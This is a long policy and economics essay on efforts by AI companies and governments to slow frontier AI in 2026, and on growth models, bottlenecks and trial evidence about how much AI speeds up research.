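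OpenAI's competitors kept releasing models. Meta and xAI released models in August. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, two days into OpenAI's second pause, and Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September, the day before it ended. These companies had trained their models well beforehand, so the releases don't show that anyone sped up to exploit the pause. OpenAI also started rolling out GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, between its two pauses.

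A company can lose more of its lead by holding back a finished model. Tech Trenches cites a post in which Amodei said Anthropic had held back its Mythos model from February to June and had probably given up much of its several-month lead. That delay was longer than any of the training pauses, but it affected deployment. Anthropic still had the model and the progress that went into it.

### A delay that outsiders can't see

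Anthropic's November delay is the best example of a company slowing down before anything had gone wrong. In *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, Lotz (2026) reports that, according to Amodei, neither a security incident nor a credible concern about one had prompted it. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) adds that dozens of engineers have moved from capabilities to safety and security, and that more than 100 other employees are following. Smaller-scale research continues, which will recover some of the lost time.

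Tech Trenches asks how anyone outside Anthropic would know that the delay had happened, since nobody else saw the original schedule or will see pretraining begin. Anthropic also released two new models on 9 November, so its customers noticed no interruption. Tech Trenches concedes that the company had already disclosed a delay of "more than a month" in the prospectus for its stock market listing, where a false statement carries legal risk. It concludes that Anthropic probably did change its schedule in some way.

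In Fudenberg and Koh's first model, one firm's decision to stop can lead its rival to stop, but only if the rival sees the decision quickly and believes it. A company can't have this effect by privately delaying an unpublished schedule, even if the delay is sincere. Anthropic and OpenAI have both promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies, which could eventually make such a delay visible.

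Anthropic also announced an experiment that might matter more than the delay. After training a model that advances the frontier, it will wait 14 days before using that model for research on making later ones more capable, though safety and security work can start immediately. Amodei sees the waiting period as a first step towards a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better versions of themselves without human guidance.

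A 14-day wait does little to slow AI development at present speeds, but it would do more if each model helped to build the next one faster. Suppose a developer produces a new generation every four months. The wait lengthens that cycle by at most 12 per cent, and by less if the older model keeps working on the next one in the meantime. If a model could one day build its successor in a week, the same wait would make each cycle three times as long. Amodei wants American law to require 60 to 90 days, which would allow a developer at most four to six such generations a year. However, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, the legal wait would apply only to a model that was much more capable than its predecessors, so a developer might avoid it by advancing in many small steps.

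### Companies ask for rules

In July 2026, about 1,337 employees of the leading Western AI companies signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". The signatories included the chief executive of Anthropic, the head of the AI company Safe Superintelligence, and chief scientists or co-founders from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. They wrote that AI research might soon be automated, that society might need time to respond, and that every company and country was under pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop ways to control the pace of AI development. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, reproduces the statement in *Import AI 467*.

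The signatories asked for the ability to slow AI development later rather than an immediate slowdown, a much smaller request than the 2023 letter's. But they would have to obey the resulting rules themselves, whereas the 2023 letter came mostly from people outside the leading companies.

On 12 September, Amodei went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), arguing that developers must improve capabilities more slowly so that work on preventing the risks can keep up. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, reported that the four biggest AI companies had endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. Altman and Musk agreed publicly. If beliefs about the risk drive the race, as Barnett argued, this change in what developers said they believed was significant.

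Their actions changed less. On 30 November, the day Anthropic announced its delay, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published an essay proposing limits on how far AI could exceed human intelligence. According to a longer Chinese version of the UA.News article, a company would have to prove that its safeguards worked before moving to each new level of capability. OpenAI suggested perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts the next piece of text, as a rough measure of capability. Its chief scientist admitted that laboratories calculate perplexity differently, which makes their results hard to compare. OpenAI did not explain the government's role or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

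Amodei's proposals are more specific about enforcement. He wants regulators to be able to block the training, internal use or release of a model whose risks are unacceptable. Diario TI notes that he prefers limits on capability to caps on compute and would let a qualified agency set the thresholds. Since nobody can reliably predict a model's capabilities in advance, the agency would probably have to test models during training and order developers to stop partway, after they had spent much of the money.

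The companies say they want to slow down, but they may need a law that lets them do it together. UA.News reports that competition authorities could treat an agreement among rivals to slow down as a cartel, and that OpenAI has asked members of Congress whether such an agreement would be legal. If it isn't, AI companies have failed to coordinate partly because of rules made for other industries, which Congress could change.

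Critics suspect the companies have other motives. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, accused Anthropic in 2025 of using fear to get rules that would protect it from competitors. Reed Albergotti, an editor at Semafor, thinks a slowdown would help the companies financially, because each more capable model costs far more than the last. Either motive could make the companies' warnings less sincere, but it would also make a slowdown easier to arrange, because the companies would lose less from it. Jensen Huang, who led Nvidia until his resignation in late 2026, disagreed that the industry needed to slow down, but Nvidia profits from selling AI chips.

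### Is a slower pace enough?

Amodei (2026), *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls stopping or pausing AI development "infeasible and undesirable". His reasons are that authoritarian states must not get there first, that the benefits are great, and that people can build AI safely. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Amodei asserts this last point more than he argues for it. Mowshowitz accepts that good safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems, but he regards Anthropic's standards as far too low for superintelligence and thinks that by racing towards it the company encourages others to race too.

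Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, gives the clearest reason for slowing AI more. Writing for the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, he argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress, far longer than the American lead over China, so the United States could not gain enough time by slowing down alone. He recommends pausing AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that America is serious, and then trying very hard to negotiate. If that fails, he would resume as slowly as competition with China allows.

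His plan falls between the positions that Shulman and Larks took on unilateral pauses. It starts with a unilateral pause but doesn't depend on China copying it. How good the plan is depends on how long the negotiations take. If the American lead is six months and the talks last a year, the United States would either lose its lead or have to restart development before the talks finished. Amodei's view depends just as heavily on a guess about time, because a modest slowdown is enough only if researchers can solve the remaining safety problems fairly soon.

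A report summarised by Fudan University in Shanghai also argues against a laboratory stopping alone, because it would fall behind without achieving its safety aims. The report proposes instead that frontier laboratories in several countries stop together, subject to verification. Interest in a conditional pause therefore extends beyond the West, though a university's summary of a report is weak evidence of what the Chinese government would accept.

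### Governments did not slow AI

On 29 September, Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, signed an accord on superintelligence at the White House. The accord is voluntary and unenforceable in court. It covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board. These terms concern how carefully companies supervise their work, and the companies could meet all of them without slowing development.

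Trump has rejected anything stronger. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* quotes his opposition to "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" superintelligence, though he also said people had to be careful with it. Some members of Congress disagree, including Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat who called in November for an urgent pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence. The Republicans had just lost ground in the midterm elections, and Lotz expects the balance of power in Washington to shift. So far the states have done most of the regulating, and Amodei wants any federal law to leave them free to set stricter rules.

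American voters appear to be more cautious than their president. In a Gallup survey of about 3,000 adults in spring 2025, 80 per cent wanted the government to keep rules on AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly as a result. In a Future of Life Institute survey of 2,000 adults that autumn, 64 per cent thought either that nobody should develop superhuman AI until it was proven safe and controllable, or that nobody should ever develop it. The institute itself campaigns for a ban, and it is much easier to prefer safety to speed in a survey than to accept slower growth or a Chinese lead. Still, these results suggest that public demand is not what prevents a slowdown.

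The United States and China have at least started to talk about AI. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported in September that the White House said the dialogue would meet by November. *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (Sputnik, 2026), from a Russian state outlet, quotes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying in November that the two countries were setting up a direct channel for warnings about serious AI incidents. He also expected them to share methods of testing models before release.

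Trump and Xi then met for an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that they agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, but VOA notes that no written statement included this agreement. *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), from the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, reports that Xi called for coordination against AI safety risks and for AI to remain under human control. It is unclear whether the dialogue also held a separate session by the November deadline. A warning channel could build some of the trust that a later agreement would need, but neither leader offered to slow development.

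### Slowing a rival with chip controls

A government that can't persuade a rival to slow down can try to limit its access to computing power. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. This is the longest-running attempt to slow another country's AI development, and American officials are still trying to close gaps in the restrictions.

On 16 November 2026, the Commerce Department acted to stop Chinese companies from using American chips in other countries' data centres. According to HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*, exporters now need licences to send such chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, though companies with headquarters in the United States are exempt. The rule took effect on the day Trump and Xi met. Four years into the controls, American officials still thought Chinese companies could get around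 them by renting chips abroad. Smugglers had also already taken chips into China.

VOA reports that the American government also allows sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to China under licence. Trump has suggested selling China the newer Blackwell chips in two or three years, once they are no longer the most advanced. Older chips still add to China's computing power, since a developer can make up for slower chips by using more of them, though this costs more money and uses more electricity.

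The controls haven't prevented China from developing advanced AI. Three years after the controls began, Scher and colleagues thought that if American companies stopped, the nearest Chinese one would catch up in about six months. The gap might have been smaller without the controls, but it might also be mostly due to America's larger investment or earlier start, and we can't tell which from its size alone. The controls have at most slowed China down, and they weren't a trial of a complete chip embargo, which nobody has attempted.

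The chip controls might also help or hinder a later agreement. A longer American lead would give American companies more room to be careful, which is why Amodei wants to keep the controls while the two countries coordinate on safety. But the controls also give China a stronger reason to build its own chip industry, and a second supply chain would make it harder to enforce a halt by controlling the supply of chips. They also cause resentment. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* lists AI chips among the main unresolved disputes, and HeadTopics reports that China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures if Washington pressed ahead with the new rule.

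### From one company's pause to a general halt

The events of 2026 show that an AI company can hold back despite competition. OpenAI stopped valuable work while its competitors carried on, and Anthropic postponed its next model, by its own account without being forced to. However, these delays lasted only days or weeks, and each company could end its own at any time. They are weak evidence about whether a company would give up a whole generation of models, or wait for years while a rival moved ahead.

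No government has yet imposed a ban on frontier AI that covers every developer and is enforced with inspections and penalties, so AI's continued progress doesn't show that a halt can't work. Similarly, if one fishing boat stays in port for a week, the total catch hardly changes, but that doesn't show that a fishing ban would fail, because a ban would apply to every boat and be enforced.

The record so far is evidence against a halt soon. The American president opposes one, and most of the company leaders who are keenest to slow development still want to continue it. But the record covers less than four years and only one attempt at international talks, and opinion within the industry changed a great deal in the last few months of that period. In 2023 the heads of the leading laboratories ignored a request for a six-month pause, but by late 2026 several of them were asking for limits that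 would bind their own companies.

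## Growth models of AI as an accelerator of technology

The claim that AI accelerates other technologies doesn't depend on whether anyone can stop AI, and economists were discussing a version of it well before ChatGPT. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Innovation* (Cockburn, Henderson and Stern, 2019) argued that AI would make existing work more productive, but that its effect on how people innovate might eventually be larger.

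They distinguish two ways an invention can matter beyond its own field. A general-purpose technology spreads to many sectors, prompts further inventions in them, and keeps improving rapidly. The electric motor did this in factories, farms, shops and house-building. A "method of inventing", a phrase the economist Zvi Griliches used in writing about hybrid corn, changes how people search for new products. Corn breeders had concentrated on self-fertilised plants, but once they understood cross-breeding, they had a way to produce new varieties suited to many places.

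A method of inventing can be useful in only a narrow field. Genetically engineered research mice, for example, transformed parts of biomedicine but were useless for designing aircraft. Cockburn and colleagues thought machine learning might be both a method of inventing and a general-purpose technology, and they considered this combination poorly understood. Their evidence was thin, since no drug found with machine learning had yet reached the market. If they are right, weak acceleration is true, but its size depends on how much technology the extra research produces.

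### Ideas get harder to find

Growth economists usually answer that with an equation for the production of research:

g = αS ÷ Aᵝ

- A is the level of technology, usually measured by how much an economy produces from a given amount of labour and capital.
- g is the yearly growth rate of A.
- S is research effort, counted in researchers.
- α is a constant that sets the scale.
- β is how quickly ideas get harder to find as technology advances.

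If β is zero, the same number of researchers can produce the same growth rate forever. If β is positive, each researcher adds less to growth as A rises, and steady growth requires S to grow β times as fast as A.

Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, measured this for the United States. Research effort had risen 23-fold since the 1930s while productivity growth had slowed a little, so growth per researcher had fallen 41-fold. It halved about every 13 years, so the country had to double its research effort that often to keep growing at the same rate. They estimate β at 3.4 for the whole economy.

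They found similar declines in almost every area they studied. Growth per researcher halved every 10 years in computer chips, and the number of new drugs per researcher halved every 20 years. Chips nevertheless have the lowest β of the main cases, at 0.2. Chip research became less productive quickly because the industry expanded it so much, and progress stayed fast because the ideas were not getting much harder to find. Clancy reviews these results and other evidence in *Innovation gets (mostly) harder* and concludes that innovation does mostly get harder.

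The decline may have other causes. Bloom and colleagues mention that established firms may do more research merely to defend their market position, and that governments may have spent too little on basic science. If so, the 3.4 figure overstates how much harder new ideas have become to find, and AI would face weaker diminishing returns than the past suggests.

The equation also shows why a single improvement in research tools doesn't produce lasting acceleration. If a new tool permanently doubles what every researcher can do, growth doubles at first but gradually returns to its old rate because researchers reach the harder ideas sooner. With β at 3.4, technology ends up about 23 per cent more advanced than it would have been, or about 14 years ahead at the usual growth of 1.5 per cent a year. That is a large benefit, but far less than a century of progress in a decade, which would require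 AI to keep multiplying research effort every year.

### A century of progress in a decade

MacAskill and Moorhouse argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that AI would accelerate technological progress. They measure AI research effort as the number of remote human researchers needed to make the same contribution. In early 2025, human research effort was growing about 4 per cent a year. The computing power available to run AI models was growing about 2.5-fold a year, and the cost of running a model of given ability was falling about tenfold a year. Together, these trends allow the number of AI workers to grow 25-fold each year, a growth rate 600 times that of human research effort.

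Growth this fast has little effect while AI does only a tiny share of research, but that share would soon grow. If AI contributed 1 per cent as much as human researchers and its contribution grew 25-fold a year, it would overtake them in about a year and a half. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI to match human research effort within two decades and possibly within one, meaning that AI systems could collectively do almost all the thinking that research requires. From then on, total research effort would grow at roughly the same rate as AI's contribution.

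They calculate that making a century of progress in a decade requires research effort to grow about 600-fold over those ten years, almost doubling every year. Their estimate allows for ideas getting harder to find and for researchers duplicating each other's work.

In their conservative scenario, AI doesn't speed up its own improvement, and it reaches parity only after power shortages have stopped training runs from growing. Each year, ordinary progress in methods still makes AI about 2.5 times as efficient, and the computing power for running it doubles. Research effort therefore grows fivefold a year, or about ten million-fold in a decade, and they think this would bring more than 300 years of progress at today's pace. In their aggressive scenario, where AI does speed up its own improvement, effort grows a hundred trillion-fold.

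The gap between 600 and ten million is so wide that the argument holds even under quite pessimistic assumptions about ideas. The table compares their estimate with the results of the research equation, using values for β and productivity growth from Bloom and colleagues. In the last row, doubling the number of researchers raises their combined output by only 68 per cent, because some of their work overlaps.

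| Assumptions about research | Growth in effort needed for a century in a decade | Progress from ten million-fold growth |
|---|---|---|
| MacAskill and Moorhouse | 600-fold | Over 300 years |
| β = 3.4 | 2,500-fold | About 250 years |
| β = 2.7, with crowding | 10,000-fold | About 210 years |

Disagreements about how fast ideas get harder to find therefore matter less than the assumptions about AI. One of these is that methods keep improving for ten years after training runs stop growing. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff et al., 2026) cites evidence that better methods have helped large training runs more than small ones. In an extreme version of this pattern, AI would eventually stop improving if training compute stopped growing, however good the methods became. If efficiency didn't improve at all in the conservative scenario, research effort would grow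 only about 1,000-fold, enough to meet the 600-fold requirement but not the other two in the table.

The scenario also assumes that computing power for running AI will grow 1,000-fold over a decade in which there isn't enough electricity for larger training runs. Both could be true, because companies can run finished models at many scattered sites and chips keep getting more efficient, but a power shortage bad enough to stop larger training runs would probably slow this growth too. AI companies would also have to keep using a substantial share of that computing power for research rather than for customers.

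The argument depends most on the assumption that AI effort can replace human effort throughout the research process. The definition of parity partly includes this assumption, since it means that AI can do almost all of the thinking. But a system that does 95 per cent of a researcher's tasks is worth less than 95 per cent of a researcher if the project has to wait for somebody to do the rest.

Many AI researchers seem to expect such a delay. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports a survey in which the median respondent put the chance of dramatically faster technological progress at 20 per cent two years after machines reached human level, and at 80 per cent after thirty years. If they are right, the acceleration is likely to come, but more slowly than MacAskill and Moorhouse expect.

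### The steps that AI doesn't speed up

A bottleneck is a step that AI doesn't speed up and that therefore limits the whole. Suppose AI makes a share s of the work in a research project k times faster and leaves the rest alone. If the project used to take one year, it now takes (1 − s) + s/k years, so the total speed-up is

1 ÷ ((1 − s) + s/k)

Computer engineers know this as Amdahl's law. The table gives some values.

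| Share of the work sped up (s) | 10 times faster | 100 times faster | Instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.80 | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 0.91 | 5.5 | 10 | 11 |
| 0.95 | 6.9 | 17 | 20 |
| 0.99 | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |

If AI makes 80 per cent of a project's work 100 times as fast, the whole project goes only 4.8 times as fast. Even if AI did that 80 per cent instantly, the project would go only 5 times as fast. To make it go 10 times as fast, which would fit a century of progress into a decade, AI would have to make about 91 per cent of the work 100 times as fast.

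A fixed bottleneck is a serious problem for the argument from research effort. In the research equation, more effort always brings more progress, even if the returns diminish, but with a fixed bottleneck extra effort eventually adds almost nothing. MacAskill and Moorhouse allow for physical experiments and equipment by raising the effort required to 10,000-fold, but if a fifth of the work can't go any faster, even a trillion-fold increase in thinking won't produce a tenfold speed-up. Their argument works only if the fixed share is small or the slow steps get faster too.

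Clinical trials are probably the clearest bottleneck. Doctors who want to know whether patients survive for five years after a treatment have to wait five years. If a drug would normally take ten years to develop, including six for trials and approval, and AI made everything else a hundred times faster, the drug would still take just over six years. In other experiments, researchers have to wait for cells to grow or materials to age. They also often need new equipment or a pilot plant before they can test an idea, and construction is slow.

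MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that abundant AI thinking would also change how people do the slow steps. AI could spend the equivalent of millions of years of human work choosing and designing the most informative experiments, so researchers would need fewer. It could also get more out of old data and, in fields such as biochemistry and materials science, replace some experiments with simulations. Even modest gains would matter. If AI speeds up 80 per cent of the work a hundredfold, halving the time for the other 20 per cent raises the total speed-up from 4.8 times to 9.3 times, and cutting it to a third raises it to 13 times.

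A slow step also delays each project but doesn't necessarily limit how many can run at once. If AI found twenty promising drugs where there used to be one, companies could test them side by side. The first would still take at least six years to reach patients, but twenty might then arrive together. Testing them all at once would require twenty times as many patients, doctors and laboratories, creating a shortage of people and equipment. In principle money can fix that, though probably not within a year or two.

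Some bottlenecks are partly a matter of choice, like the ethics boards' resistance to human challenge trials. Regulators might change the rules if they saw AI producing good drugs, or become more cautious because so many new products were arriving. Public opposition can also slow construction. According to Cunningham and colleagues, it led companies to cancel at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

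For construction, MacAskill and Moorhouse rely on robots that build factories, power plants and more robots. They describe the general-purpose robots of early 2025 as about as dexterous as "an extremely drunk person" and expect humans to build the first good ones, so factories would expand gradually at first. If they are right, construction would slow research most in the early years, and the full acceleration would come later than one would calculate from AI effort alone.

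MacAskill and Moorhouse also argue that slow fields needn't hold back the average. If half of all fields moved 20 times as fast and the other half didn't speed up at all, the average speed-up would be 10.5. They think there could be a century's worth of progress even with none in medicine, provided that mathematics, computer science and simulation-heavy fields moved fast enough. This works only if the fields don't depend on each other. If every new product needed equal work from both halves, the speed-up would be just 1.9. Most technologies probably fall somewhere in between. An average would also hide large differences between fields, and a century of new software with no new medicines would be very different from what the phrase "a century in a decade" suggests.

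I would need a measured value of s to settle the matter, and nobody has one for research as a whole.

### When AI research feeds on itself

In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good wrote that a machine cleverer than any human could design even better machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow. Cunningham and colleagues point out that it might not, even if AI fully automated AI research. MacAskill and Moorhouse give an example of how progress could slow. One generation of AI researchers builds a successor that performs twice as well, that successor builds one that performs only 1.5 times as well as itself, and so on, until progress is very slow.

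The research equation shows what it takes to avoid this. A now stands for the efficiency of AI algorithms. Better algorithms make AI more capable, which adds to research effort, but each advance also leaves harder problems to solve. If a 1 per cent rise in A raises research effort by more than β per cent, growth speeds up even with no extra people or chips. If it raises effort by exactly β per cent, growth is steady, and if it raises effort by less, growth slows. Cunningham and colleagues call the first case self-sustaining acceleration.

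They then make a rough estimate of whether AI research has reached that point:

1. Algorithmic efficiency has roughly tripled each year, and so has research effort, counting both staff and computing power. This implies that β is about 1, so a doubling of efficiency must at least double research effort.
2. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of AI into one score. A doubling of efficiency adds about 4.5 points.
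3. Those 4.5 points must therefore double research effort, which works out at about 15 per cent per point.
4. Between February 2025 and the release of Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's models gained 16 points. Anthropic's staff reported that AI had made them about four times as productive, which is about 9 per cent per point.

On these figures, the loop is a little over half as strong as it needs to be. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate, which would make the loop weaker still. But they think the loop is getting stronger, because recent models have helped researchers far more than early ones did.

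The answer depends heavily on the inputs. Cunningham and colleagues also list an estimate that algorithmic efficiency is rising tenfold a year. Changing only that input lowers the threshold to about 7 per cent per point, which makes the loop already strong enough. However, research effort has probably also been growing faster than threefold, which would raise the threshold again. If AI has only doubled productivity, the gain per point is about 4 per cent, and the loop is too weak on either estimate. In a METR note (2026), two of the paper's authors call the calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

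Under another of the paper's formulas, the loop could remain too weak to sustain itself. The formula multiplies the share of research spending that goes on running AI by the value of one extra point of capability, expressed as an increase in the number of AI workers. Estimates from 2023, which may not fit today's models, put that value at 15 to 30 per cent. At 30 per cent, companies would have to spend just over half their research budgets on running AI to reach that point. At 15 per cent, even the whole budget would fall slightly short. On these estimates, handing more research to AI doesn't guarantee an explosion.

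Bottlenecks can also end an acceleration after it has begun. If training an AI involves two processes and AI is good at improving only one, the other will account for nearly all of the cost once the first becomes cheap, just as clinical trials come to take up nearly all of a drug's development time. Some improvements also have a natural limit. If a program already uses a chip at 50 per cent of its capacity, nobody can make it more than twice as efficient. Cunningham and colleagues therefore think AI progress may come in spurts.

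MacAskill and Moorhouse are more optimistic, giving the loop roughly an even chance of producing accelerating progress. They are considering AI that can replace human researchers, whereas the 9 per cent figure comes from a period when AI mostly assisted them, so the two estimates conflict less than they seem to. Forecasters whom METR surveyed in August 2025 were more doubtful about the near future. The median expert put the chance that growth in effective compute would triple by 2029 at 20 per cent, and the median superforecaster (someone with an excellent forecasting record) put it at 8 per cent.

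A strong loop wouldn't necessarily accelerate other technologies. AI might become very good at improving algorithms, where a computer can check the result quickly, while improving much less at running a laboratory or judging which scientific questions matter. Cunningham and colleagues think this kind of narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term than a broad one. It would probably spread to mathematics and software, and perhaps later to other fields. But for a time AI could improve much faster than it transformed medicine or energy, which would fit weak acceleration better than strong.

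Rapid AI progress is not evidence that a self-improvement loop has become self-amplifying. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) shows that progress can be fast because research is productive, and that a loop can become self-amplifying before anyone notices an acceleration. In its model, developers who share improvements can also make the field as a whole self-amplifying, even if no developer would be on its own. A company that measured only its own loop could therefore miss the acceleration, and pausing its own research might not stop it.

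## Experiments and field data on how much AI speeds up research

Estimates of AI's effect on research speed range from a slowdown to a more than tenfold speedup, and much of the spread comes from differences in how it was measured. Randomised trials decide by chance who may use AI or on which tasks, so the groups should otherwise be alike. Field studies compare people before and after they took up AI, or users with non-users, and have to estimate what would have happened without it. Surveys ask people for their own estimates, such as the fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff reported.

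### Randomised trials

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial that METR ran between February and June 2025 with 16 experienced software developers. The developers listed 246 real tasks, averaging about two hours each, from large open-source projects that they had worked on for an average of five years. A simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI on each task. When they could, they mostly used the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet.

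The tasks took 19 per cent longer with AI. Before starting, the developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24 per cent, and afterwards they believed it had saved them 20 per cent. Experts in economics had predicted a saving of 39 per cent, and experts in machine learning had predicted 38 per cent.

The trial was small, and its confidence interval ran from tasks taking 2 per cent longer to 39 per cent longer. The developers also knew their projects unusually well, which left less for AI to add, and fewer than half had used Cursor before. The slowdown is poor evidence about the average developer and even worse about the models of late 2026. The developers' misjudgement of AI's effect is likely to be a more lasting problem. People who had spent months using AI were wrong about its effect by about 40 percentage points, and thought it had sped them up when it had slowed them down.

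METR (2026) started a follow-up in August 2025 with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones, who worked on more than 800 tasks. They had newer tools, including AI agents such as Claude Code. With AI, the returning developers took 18 per cent less time on tasks, making them about 1.2 times as fast, and the new developers took 4 per cent less. Both confidence intervals include the possibility of no effect.

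METR calls these results unreliable and thinks they probably understate the speed-up. Some developers refused to take part because they would have had to do half their work without AI. Of those who did take part, between 30 and 50 per cent withheld some tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI and twenty without. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably also discouraged participation. The more useful AI becomes, the harder it is to find people willing to work without it, so trials like this may stop working when the speed-up becomes large.

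*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the most informative trial outside software. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience had eight weeks to work alone in a biology laboratory on five tasks that together resembled the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. Half could use only the internet. The others could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, such as Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3, without the usual safety filters.

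The trial's primary result was null: 4 of the 77 people with AI completed the three core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks and successfully grew cells about six days sooner. In an analysis planned after the fact, Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical one about 1.4 times as likely, though the plausible range was wide, from 0.74 to 2.62 times.

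The null result is largely due to the difficulty of the work. Hong and colleagues had expected about 19 per cent of the internet group and 40 per cent of the AI group to finish, but so few did that the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting an effect that doubled the odds of success. The result is still evidence against a very large effect from those models. Over the eight weeks, participants with AI lost some confidence in it, while those without it became surer that it would have helped. Both groups rated YouTube as their most useful resource, perhaps because handling cells is easier to learn from a video than from a chatbot's description.

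A trained biologist could probably get more from the same models by noticing their mistakes. The trial is therefore less relevant to the pace of professional research than to Joy's fear that knowledge alone would let small groups do enormous damage. AI companies have since replaced the models used in both the biology trial and METR's first trial, and nobody seems to have published a comparable laboratory trial with 2026 models.

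The largest trial by far tested a much milder intervention. In mid-2024, Wang, Liang and colleagues (2026, *Human-AI Collaboration in Science at Scale*) took 31,020 preprints, which are papers posted online before formal review, and emailed researchers feedback on half of them, written by the AI models of the time. Researchers who got the feedback posted 12.55 per cent more revisions over the next month, but revisions are so rare that this came to one extra revision for every 200 papers. The other researchers received no email, so a reminder that the paper existed may have prompted some of the changes. The gains were clearest among early-career researchers and those outside English-speaking countries, who often have fewer colleagues to ask for comments. That is a good reason to offer AI feedback, but an increase in revisions doesn't show that discoveries came faster.

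### What people report

Workers report much larger speedups from AI than the trials found. Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, mostly developers, researchers and academics. The median respondent said AI made their work three times as fast. The median estimate of how much more valuable their work had become was between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on the wording of the question.

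The speed-up on people's tasks can differ from the increase in the value of their work because AI changes which tasks they take on. A researcher might use AI to build an interactive display of their data in an hour instead of a week. That is a large speed-up, but without AI the researcher would not have built the display, because it wasn't worth a week's work. Growth models require the increase in value, which people find harder to judge than the speed-up.

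METR also has doubts about the value figure. Its own staff, who know about the 2025 trial, gave lower answers than any other group. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more of the value questions. METR could look at the public work of two of them and concluded that both had overstated their gains. About 2 per cent of the people it emailed responded, and enthusiasts may have been more likely to reply.

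In *AI-Assisted Scientific Assessment* (2026), climate researchers used an AI assistant to draft a scientific assessment. All of them thought it had made them at least twice as fast, and nearly a third said more than ten times. They wrote most of the final report themselves, and none fully trusted the assistant. They may be right about the speed-up, but METR's developers were just as sure that AI had made them faster, and they were wrong.

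### One company's attempt to double its output

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their productivity, measured in merged pull requests, within a year. A pull request is a set of code changes that a developer submits for review, and merging adds them to the main program. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. The developers used Cursor and later Claude Code, and the study period included the releases of Claude Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6.

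By April 2026, the average active developer was submitting 2.09 times as many pull requests as in early 2025. Some of the increase came from changes that affected everyone at the company. He and colleagues compared developers with others at the company in the same month and estimated that AI multiplied output by 1.46. Output rose about 12 per cent when a developer started using AI and kept rising as they used it more. Two stricter methods gave gains of 14 and 18 per cent, neither statistically significant at the usual level. He and colleagues think these methods understate an effect that grows over time, but acknowledge that its true size is uncertain because developers chose when and how heavily to use AI.

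The extra work looks real. The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, so developers weren't just splitting their work into smaller pieces, and extra working days explain at most a fifth of the gain. But between July 2025 and April 2026, monthly spending on Claude Code rose from $42 to $856 per developer, and spending per pull request rose more than tenfold.

Adopting AI also raised output much more in newer projects, by 44 per cent in those started since 2022 compared with a statistically insignificant 12 per cent in older ones. This may partly explain METR's first result, since the developers in that study were all working on large, mature projects.

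The company's total number of pull requests rose 3.1-fold, while the number of people reviewing them rose only 1.5-fold. The company handled the difference mainly by having AI do more of the reviewing. The share of pull requests that a human reviewed fell from 89 to 68 per cent, and the share on which a human reviewer commented fell from about 39 to 21 per cent. The share of changes that developers later undid didn't rise, so quality probably didn't collapse, though slower kinds of damage might not appear in these data.

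In terms of the bottleneck formula, the company sped up its slowest step partly by doing less of it. A research laboratory could likewise cut back on its own checks, but it would run a similar risk.

The company was very keen on AI and put no limits on its use, so He and colleagues regard its results as an upper bound for the industry. They found similar gains among junior and senior engineers. By contrast, Utrecht University's *Productivity of AI use in software coding not equal among users* describes a study in *Science* of more than 30 million contributions by about 160,000 developers, which found that less experienced developers used AI most but only experienced ones became more productive. The study's data on AI use stop at the end of 2024, before coding agents were common, which might explain the difference.

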